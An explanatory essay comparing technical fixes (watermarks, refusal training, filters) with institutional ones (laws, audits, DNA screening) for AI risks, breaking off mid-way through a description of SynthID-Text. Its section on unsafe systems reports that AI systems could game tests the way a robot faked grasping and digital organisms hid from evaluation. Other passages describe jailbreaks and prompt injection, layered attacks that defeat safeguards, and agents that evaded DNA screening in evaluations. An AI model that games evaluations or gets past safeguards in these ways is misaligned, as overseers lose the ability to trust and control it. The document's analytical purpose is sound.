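# When institutional fixes beat technical fixes for the same AI risk

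## What counts as a technical fix, an institutional fix and a fair comparison

A technical fix for an AI risk changes the technology, while an institutional fix changes what people and firms do with it. For example, an image generator can produce a photorealistic picture of a politician in handcuffs. Its developer can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels that a matching detector can find later. A legislature can instead require anyone who makes such a picture to disclose that it is AI-generated. Both measures aim to keep viewers from mistaking an invented event for a real one, and either can fail if someone edits out the watermark or ignores the law.

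The same choice between technical and institutional fixes arises for weapons advice, sexual deepfakes and AI agents that act against their instructions. Which kind works better is largely an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on how we define each kind and how we compare them.

### Two kinds of fix, and some hard cases

A technical fix is a change to a model, its output or its hardware that aims to reduce a risk whatever users intend. An institutional fix is a law, rule, contract or organisational practice that reduces a risk by changing what people and firms may do, must do or gain from doing. A comparison pairs one fix of each kind, both aimed at the same harm from the same actors. A licence that forbids customers to use a model for fraud is institutional even though it comes with the software, because nothing in the software stops a fraudster who ignores the licence.

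Many measures combine a technical fix with an institutional one. When a law mandates a watermark, the pattern is the technical fix and the duty to embed it is the institutional fix. The technical fix can fail because someone forges the pattern, and the institutional fix can fail because a developer releases a generator that doesn't embed it. A report that "the watermarking law failed" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these happened.

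A chip that enforces an export rule by not working outside permitted countries is harder to classify. The circuit is technical because it acts on everyone who holds the chip, honest or not, but a government sets the list of permitted countries and can change it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, classes hardware monitoring as a technical safeguard and gives regulatory compliance as one of its uses. It adds that such mechanisms cannot monitor for every kind of threat and that some need specialised hardware.

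A company might switch off a feature, such as editing photographs of real people. The missing feature is a technical obstacle for would-be abusers, but only company policy keeps it switched off, and the company can reverse that policy the next morning if a rival starts to offer the feature.

Asking what a person would have to defeat to cause the harm helps to classify the fix in all these cases. A pattern, a set of trained parameters or a circuit points to a technical fix, while a prohibition, a penalty or an identity check points to an institutional one. If the answer includes both kinds, the measure is a bundle, and its record is informative only if we can tell which part failed.

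### Substitutes, complements and mandates

A technical fix and an institutional fix are substitutes when either could do the job alone, so that success with one lowers the value of the other. For example, a developer worried about dangerous biology can remove the relevant texts from a model's training data, or leave them in and offer the model only to vetted laboratories. If removing the texts works, vetting the laboratories adds little. Comparing substitutes is directly useful because a firm with a limited budget may have to choose between them.

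Two fixes are complements when each covers what the other misses. Biosecurity specialists mostly think in these terms. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts converged on layered defences, from safeguards and access controls on AI models to screening of DNA orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise describes tiered access, restricted release of model weights and incident reporting as complements to technical safeguards. The same review cites evaluations in which AI agents completed multistep tasks that included evading DNA screening. This is a problem for the layered view, because a model whose safeguards have failed may also help an attacker get past the DNA supplier's screening.

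In a third group of cases, an institution gets the technical fix deployed. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, such as the victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Left alone, firms will therefore tend to install too little protection. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of voluntary commitments which found that companies had kept them unevenly, putting most effort into content provenance measures such as watermarking and least into protecting model weights. Governments have begun to make some of these practices mandatory. South Korea's Basic Act on AI, for instance, introduces disclosure and labelling requirements.

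When a law requires firms to use a watermark, the useful comparison is between voluntary and required use of the same watermark, and the law's contribution is the difference in how much it is used. Asking whether the law beats the watermark makes as little sense as asking whether a seat-belt law beats a seat belt, because the law works by getting more firms to use the watermark.

The two fixes can also interfere with each other. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that developers who monitor users and cut off suspicious accounts sometimes hinder legitimate safety research. This presumably slows the discovery of flaws that developers need to train out of their models.

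### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison needs a technical fix and an institutional fix that address the same harm, and harm is easy to confuse with what precedes it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes harms, which are negative impacts that have occurred, from hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, and argues that addressing hazards one component at a time may not reduce the harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, after which attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay criticises governance centred on models, but its distinction applies equally to institutional fixes. A count of statutes passed or audits completed measures a component, as does a watermark's detection rate. Systematic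 data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, so most comparisons rely on proxies.

A fair comparison also tests both fixes against the same kind of actor. It would be unfair to compare a watermark that a skilled forger removes with a disclosure law that an ordinary advertiser obeys, since the forger would probably break the law as well. How well a fix works can depend heavily on the actor. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues, removing a dangerous model from a hosting platform is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

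Timing can bias the comparison in either direction. The best AI systems improve from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Judging a law in its first months, before any enforcement, will underrate it, while judging a filter only on the day of its release will miss later patches and attacks.

Finally, a fair comparison counts failures in the same unit. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone feeds a model specially crafted input to get round its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, which gives a *p* of about 7 per cent. An advocate could therefore quote 7 per cent per try and a critic 50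 per cent per ten tries for the same safeguard. Failures of laws, by contrast, are undercounted because authorities can count only the violations they discover.

### Four tests of robustness, and a separate bill

Robustness means how well a fix holds up, and it has four parts.

Resistance is the effort a determined adversary needs to defeat the fix. It was very low for some models' safety training, which researchers got past just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

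Coverage is the share of relevant models, firms or users that the fix reaches. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial DNA synthesis providers must screen their orders before risk falls meaningfully. By its account, full coverage is unnecessary as long as outsiders cannot tell which providers screen.

Durability is how long a fix keeps working as technology, costs and politics change. For example, several current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers questions, which doesn't count toward that threshold.

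Repair is how quickly someone notices and fixes a failure. The host of a closed model can send a correction to every user at once, but anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

These tests interact. An attacker who can choose among suppliers will go to the least protected one, so a strong watermark on three generators does little if a fourth has none. But covering a few large products may be enough for a careless user who takes whatever tool is popular.

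A fair comparison should measure the burden on legitimate users separately from robustness. If it measured robustness alone, the best fix would always be to withdraw the product. Among technical fixes, content filters use extra computing power, and training that makes a model lose dangerous knowledge also removes some good uses of it. For example, either a public health student or an attacker might ask about weaknesses in a country's biothreat planning. Among institutional fixes, vetting burdens honest applicants, and limits on open-weight release fall hardest on researchers in poorer regions who cannot afford to train their own models.

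### The pairs

Five pairs recur in the debate.

| Harm | Technical fix | Institutional fix |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made media that people take for genuine | Watermarks and provenance metadata | Provenance law |
| Help with weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes | Refusal training and safeguard classifiers | Limits on chips, computing power or model access |
| Biological attack | Biology safeguards in AI models | Screening of DNA orders |
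| Sexual deepfakes | Image filters | Deepfake law |
| AI agents that misbehave | Alignment training | Outside scrutiny |

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Unlike a watermark, the record is separate from the content itself. A provenance law requires makers or publishers to mark or label AI-made content, or to keep it detectable.

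Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Attackers would most like to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The institutional counterparts to these technical fixes are compute access controls and gated access. Compute access controls are legal limits on who may buy advanced AI chips or rent large amounts of computing power. Under gated access, a developer offers a powerful model only to users it has identified or vetted.

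Biology safeguards apply the same techniques to knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen, and they also remove hazardous material from training data. In DNA order screening, companies that make genetic material to order check the customer and look for dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats such screening as a technical safeguard, and it does run on software. It counts here as an institutional fix because it changes what a supplier will sell and to whom, rather than changing an AI model, output or chip.

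Image filters stop a generator from accepting or returning certain sexual content, and deepfake laws punish people who make or share it. Alignment training is meant to make a model tend to use its abilities as people intend. Outside scrutiny includes third-party audits, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

### How researchers sort the evidence

The literature rarely arranges measures in pairs. The largest catalogue, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists 831 measures drawn from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The team tried several groupings, including a simple division between measures that act on the model and measures that act on human behaviour. They chose a combination of that division and the stages of an AI system's life because it accommodated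 the largest share of the measures. The result has 23 subcategories in four categories: operational process (295 measures, 36 per cent), governance and oversight (248, 30 per cent), transparency and accountability (171, 21 per cent), and technical and security (101, 12 per cent). The other 16 measures did not fit any category.

Technical fixes make up about an eighth of the list, and model alignment, with nine entries, about 1 per cent. These figures show how often documents mention a measure, not how well it works, and the documents are mostly frameworks for organisations. Two government publications, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 entries. The categories also don't match a split between technical and institutional fixes. Saeri and colleagues class the labelling of AI-generated content as a technical control and access management as an operational one.

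The catalogue has two larger gaps that make it hard to compare fixes. Many entries don't name the risk they are supposed to reduce, so nobody can match them with another fix for the same risk. Saeri and colleagues also did not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or effects on one another. An earlier account of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), calls for research on how the actions of different parties "reinforce, substitute, or undermine" each other.

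The *International AI Safety Report* series arranges measures in layers. The 2025 update has four: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment (which includes watermarks), and societal resilience. The 2026 report describes the same principle, defence in depth, as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures, and lists DNA order screening among the societal ones. It compares this approach to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially.

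This scheme treats nearly everything as a complement, and its benefit depends on the layers failing independently. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through. If the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second, one in ten gets through and the second layer adds nothing. AI safeguards probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The 2025 update cites research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated several layers of safeguards.

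Few studies put a technical fix and an institutional fix for the same risk to the same test. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) does, using forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It meets the conditions of a fair comparison unusually well because participants estimated the probability of the same event, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under different assumptions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With safeguards against jailbreaks on AI models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and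 orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. Taken at face value, the two measures together removed about nine-tenths of the added risk.

That headline figure does not separate their effects. The model half of the package also included a requirement that frontier models stay proprietary, which is itself an institutional fix. The estimates are also opinions about a hypothetical world, from a panel that underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one test. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

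## How advocates argue for each kind of fix, and what surveyed experts prefer

Because direct comparisons are rare, most people who favour one kind of fix rely on argument. Much of that argument is about whether to place a defence in the model itself or somewhere between the model and its victims. This isn't quite the same as choosing between technology and institutions, and some essays people cite in favour of institutions recommend a good deal of software.

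### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known case against relying on the model for safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They start by observing that the text of a request often doesn't show whether the request is harmful. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, and a project manager could send the same words. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to.

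An attacker also decides what the model sees and can leave out anything incriminating. This takes no jailbreak, so it would work even against a model whose refusals nobody could break. That model would still have to either refuse both the phisher and the project manager or help both. Mail providers are better placed to catch phishing because their scanners can check links against a list of malicious sites. A company that hosts a model can also look back over hundreds of queries from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging each query as it arrives. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

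They apply the same reasoning to other harms. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore make good use of a model that never wrote a false sentence.

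McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, work on the most advanced AI models usually examines the model apart from any particular application.

The argument so far doesn't favour institutions over technology, since a link scanner is software and stops a phisher whatever the law says. The institutional part of the argument is that developers have an incentive not to look for misuse they can't prevent, because finding it would force them to either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside parties to lead red teaming, in which people attack a model to learn how someone could misuse it. They also want rules that make every host of a model monitor and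 report misuse, though they concede that companies disclose too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring works.

### When refusing everyone is worth the cost

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe accepts several of their points but rejects the general rule. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, so each case needs its own judgement, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

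Narayanan and Kapoor had already moved some way towards this position in a footnote. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their argument, as content that a model should refuse to generate. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, so the argument applies after all. They agreed, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is not. The only exceptions they kept were copyrighted text that a model has memorised and content that is wrong however it is used, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material.

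The missing context is the same for nudes and emails, so the difference must lie in how much benefit refusing destroys. Suppose a share *q* of some class of requests is malicious, each refusal of a malicious request averts harm *H*, and each refusal of a legitimate one destroys benefit *B*. Refusing the whole class is worthwhile when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or *H*/*B* > (1 − *q*)/*q*. If one request in a million is malicious, the average harm averted must be about a million times the average benefit lost. Ordinary email falls far short of that threshold, but detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious might meet it.

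*H* includes only harm that the attacker couldn't have caused by another route. If a comparable open-weight model will answer the same question, a closed model's refusal prevents little harm. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information for a bioweapon was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By early 2025, though, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. As models get better at laboratory work, *H* rises and the case for refusal gets stronger, even though the models still can't identify who is asking.

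A third possibility is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) shares Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. Systems that guess the context from the text are easy to fool because the user writes the text. The paper proposes verifying the user instead, through an institutional affiliation or an identity check like those that banks perform, and using the result to decide what the model may answer. This divides one class of requests into several with different values of *q*. The proposal bundles a technical filter with gated access, and it works only where a host stands between the user and the model, because anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can skip the check.

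### Why withholding the technology only buys time

The second argument for looking beyond the model rests on falling costs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides measures into two groups. Capability-modifying measures affect which AI systems developers build and who can get them. Adaptation takes the available systems as given and reduces the damage they do. It can make misuse harder or riskier to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the harm from one that succeeds. For example, to defend against a criminal who uses AI to write personalised scam emails to its staff, a company might hide their contact details, train them to recognise scams, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what was stolen.

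Bernardi and colleagues argue that capability-modifying measures will become less feasible as more people can afford to build capable models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, matching GPT-3 would cost about $4,600 by 2026. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

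In this argument, capability-modifying measures and adaptation each include both technical and institutional fixes. Capability-modifying measures include safety training, rules on deployment and terms of service, while adaptation includes tools that detect AI-made content and criminal penalties. Falling costs therefore threaten compute access controls as much as refusal training, because someone who can train a model cheaply at home needs neither a large supply of chips nor a developer's permission.

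In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting model weights and using technical safeguards. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, while any fixed capability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

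Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner would instead treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Limited restrictions are useful because they lengthen the buffer.

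How much anyone can do in that period depends on its length. Toner described the lag before open models catch up as months or years. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. In a few months, software companies can fix many flaws and governments can stockpile masks, but most legislatures can't pass a major law. Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly.

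Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and one advance that makes training cheaper could break it. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders.

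Kapoor and Narayanan's essay also contains the strongest evidence against their proposal. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies and warn hospitals and schools in time. They admit that the American federal government's record on resilience is underwhelming. When they wrote, it hadn't taken concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI risk debate support, such as transparency and audits. Restricting a few companies is tempting partly because the executive branch can do it alone.

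Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, turn this view into a research programme. They sort attitudes to AI by whether someone takes the technology's transformative potential seriously, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower progress in capabilities as the main route to safety. Defenders of existing institutions tend to take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They want a broad portfolio of defences, in which alignment is one part and resilience is the most neglected. They also call for serious reform of institutions, and so concede that the present ones aren't up to the task.

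### The case for building protection into the technology

Advocates of technical fixes argue that laws take years to pass, apply only within national borders and have little effect on people who are willing to break them. A safeguard inside a product, they say, takes effect on the day of release in every country where the company offers it, and works on users who have never heard of the law.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy, easy to repurpose". It proposes defensive AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to deviations before a person notices them. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, similarly argues that as models spread, adversaries' access to computing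 power matters less than defenders' ability to harden the systems already in use. Both proposals put technology around the model rather than in it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's email scanners do, and people who distrust regulation and people who distrust model safeguards largely agree on this approach.

Another argument is political: laws may not last. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, while encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan present this history as a warning against overreach, but it also shows that a technology can outlast the law meant to restrict it. Governments have since delayed or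 reversed some of their laws on marking AI content.

Officials can also apply a rule badly. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some form of government review of AI models before release will probably be necessary, but that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. Given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the American government, a company might pass review as much because of good relations with officials as because its model is safe.

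Each advantage of technical fixes is conditional, though. They take effect at once only while a host controls the model. They may survive a change of government but not necessarily a change of company strategy. They need no enforcement against users, but someone still has to make developers install them. Bernardi and colleagues observe that some developers release models without safeguards because safeguards can reduce a product's quality, and that small teams with access to the weights can remove them cheaply. A technical fix thus lets a government police a few dozen developers instead of millions of users. That is a large gain while developers are few, but it shrinks as cheaper training increases their number.

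### Weinberg's technological fix and three rules for when one works

A technical fix for an AI risk is appealing because it might work without people having to change their attitudes. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, popularised the term "technological fix" in the 1960s. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether engineers could get round complicated social problems in this way, by turning them into technological ones.

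Weinberg's answer was a qualified yes, and one of the examples was the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war. Johnston (2018) recounts in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* that Weinberg even hinted that engineers might eventually replace social scientists, and perhaps lawmakers, as society's best problem-solvers. But Weinberg also admitted that such fixes are "at best temporary expedients" and create new problems as they solve old ones, as Newberry notes in an encyclopedia entry on the technological fix.

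Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say when a technological fix will work in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), a commentary in *Nature*. They contrasted vaccination, which has succeeded even in badly run health systems, with the teaching of reading, which has not improved comparably despite decades of research. Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine produces immunity in nearly everyone who receives it, whatever the nurse or patient believes, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the home. The second is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

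A watermark meant to stop AI-made pictures from deceiving people fails the first rule. It can show that a particular generator made a picture, but a platform still has to run the detector and display the result, and a viewer has to notice it and believe it. The watermark partly meets the second rule, because engineers can agree on how often a detector finds it, but counting the people whom a picture deceived is much harder. It also has trouble with the third rule, because different generators use different watermarks, each of which needs its own detector.

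The same watermark does better if the aim is only to let a company check whether its own generator made a picture, because the company controls both the pattern and the detector and doesn't have to persuade viewers. The rules therefore apply to a technology together with the problem it is meant to solve. A fix that suits a narrow problem can fail on the broader one that politicians care about.

### If nobody can make the system safe

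A more radical argument is that the choice of institution hardly matters while a technical problem remains unsolved. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises rules under which a company builds an AI system, has it evaluated, then releases or reworks it. Such rules depend on a reliable test, and Korzekwa argues that none exists for advanced AI.

Some of the evidence comes from small experiments. In one, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, but the robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, a researcher tried to remove fast-replicating digital organisms by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating there, so they passed. An AI system could pass a legally required evaluation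 in a similar way. Korzekwa adds that a sufficiently capable system could do harm during development, before any release rule applies. The Lawfare article makes the related point that some of the most serious future risks may come from systems companies use internally.

A commenter on the online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* points out that a safety standard doesn't change how strong a metal rod in a car is, but that using an untested rod would be foolish. A law can keep weak rods out of cars even though it can't strengthen them. Similarly, a law can forbid anyone to build a superhuman system even though it can't align one. Korzekwa's argument therefore works against laws that permit release after a test, but not against outright prohibitions.

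Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody is on course to solve alignment in time. Because they doubt current technical fixes more than almost anyone, they call for the most ambitious institutional fix proposed, an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

Opponents doubt that a halt would hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't restrain AI either. An AI treaty may be even harder to enforce, since nuclear weapons-makers can't easily do without enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. Toner partly disagrees, because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much easier to detect than a few in a basement.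 Toner also says the case for adaptation doesn't extend to AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

Toner's own distinction suggests that a halt would become harder to enforce over time. At first it would restrict only the frontier, where enforcement is most practical. But the forbidden level of capability would stay fixed, while the cost of reaching it keeps falling as chips and training methods improve. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computing clusters unless the agreement also stopped the research that makes training cheaper. A halt is thus easier to defend as a way to gain several years for alignment research than as a permanent substitute for it.

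### What experts chose in a 2024 survey

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate 27 measures that large AI developers could take. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

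Eight measures did well on both questions. The percentages give the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Institutional |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Institutional |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Institutional |
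| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | Institutional |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Institutional |
| Risk committees and similar governance structures | 59–79% | Institutional |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Technical |
| Outside limits on risk that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Institutional |

Almost two-thirds of participants included third-party audits in their ten. By contrast, several wrote that determined users can bypass harmlessness training (the survey's term for methods that include refusal training) and that it may only superficially mask what a model can do. Many also doubted unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

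Most of the 27 options were institutional, so seven institutional measures out of eight is not clear evidence that the experts preferred institutional fixes. Only about six options were technical, meaning changes to a model or its output: data curation, harmlessness training, training against attacks, unlearning, limits on a model's capabilities, and filtering. Eight measures drawn at random from the 27 would include at most one technical measure about 41 per cent of the time. Counting restrictions on retraining and stronger information security as technical lowers the figure to about 22 per cent.

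The results for particular pairs are less favourable to institutions. Identity checks on users, the obvious institutional alternative to refusal training, scored relatively low, and 9 per cent of participants called them infeasible, the highest figure for any measure. In a preliminary survey of 15 conference attendees, the five lowest-rated measures included ethics reviews, limits on users with a history of misuse, and watermarks and other identifiers of AI-made content. The identifiers were rated low because "bad actors have open source alternatives". Uuk and colleagues left identifiers and restrictions on deepfakes out of the main survey, so it has no results for those two pairs.

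A more fundamental reason not to treat these preferences as evidence that the measures work is that participants had to imagine every measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. That assumption rules out the main ways an audit or a reporting rule could fail. It rules out far fewer of the ways harmlessness training could fail, since a skilled attacker can still break a properly installed safeguard. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may have led participants to overestimate the measures' practical impact. They also say that agreement isn't an endorsement, because the survey didn't fully consider costs.

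The survey is also limited by its sample. Only 7.9 per cent of participants worked in industry, compared with 17.2 per cent of those invited, so few had experience of putting such measures into practice. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on most of these figures, which makes the order of the table uncertain. The survey also dates from August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. The later biorisk forecasts by Williams and colleagues are also opinions, but they at least concern one specific event.

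### Where AI ethics and AI safety researchers agree

Published research provides a larger sample of expert opinion. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from two communities that often disagree. AI ethics mostly studies present harms such as discrimination, while AI safety concentrates on the risks of increasingly capable systems. The two largely ignore each other, and only 163 papers engaged seriously with the other field or combined its concerns with their own.

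The second most common theme in these 163 papers, found in 112 of them (69 per cent), was that technical safeguards work only under certain conditions and are not sufficient on their own. It appeared in 53 of the 72 papers that set the two fields' concerns side by side, 39 of the 59 that tried to connect them, and 20 of the 32 that attacked the other field's approach, so researchers who agree on little else seem to accept it.

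They disagree about what those conditions are. One paper in the collection notes that methods for reducing toxic language in AI models have made the models more biased against marginalised groups. Another proves that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. In both cases one safeguard interferes with another, so a safeguard's value depends on what else a developer is trying to protect.

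This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers implies. An AI model identified the themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't check its results against independent human judgements. None of the 59 connecting papers or the 32 confrontational ones were about robustness against attacks, while a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field were. So most of the researchers who call technical protection conditional don't build or attack it themselves. In 13 of the 38 AI safety papers that tried to connect the fields, researchers also set conditions for institutions, writing that public oversight needs knowledge and enforceable authority.

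## What mathematical results and simple models predict

Mathematics can establish some of the exact conditions under which technical safeguards work, but results about technical and institutional fixes rest on different assumptions. Proofs about watermarks and refusals assume an adversary who will try anything that might work. Models of laws and access limits usually assume a firm that weighs costs, or a rival that waits for prices to fall, and their results depend on numbers nobody knows precisely. An attacker may therefore be able to remove any watermark even though most firms obey a law requiring them, and neither result shows which fix is better.

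### How a key marks text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes how the software picks.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one approach, which favours some words over others. The software feeds the previous word into a hash function, which produces a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words. It then adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for each favoured word and picks the next word as usual. A detector with the same hash function, and any secret key used with it, can later reconstruct every split without running the model.

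A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one of their main examples, multiplies the odds of a favoured word by about 7.4. If a favoured and an unfavoured word start out equally likely, the model now picks the favoured one 88 per cent of the time. If the unfavoured word starts at 99 per cent, the bonus raises the favoured word's probability only from 1 to 7 per cent, so the model still usually picks words that were nearly certain. A stricter version of the scheme bans unfavoured words, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

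Adding a bonus changes the model's word probabilities and can make the writing slightly worse. A second approach leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The watermark uses the secret key and the few preceding words to settle the choice, instead of an arbitrary random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from.

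Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google already uses in its Gemini chatbot. As Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain, SynthID-Text holds a knockout tournament for each word:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four words to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a random-looking bit, 0 or 1, for each round of the tournament.
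3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off.
4. In each pair, a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
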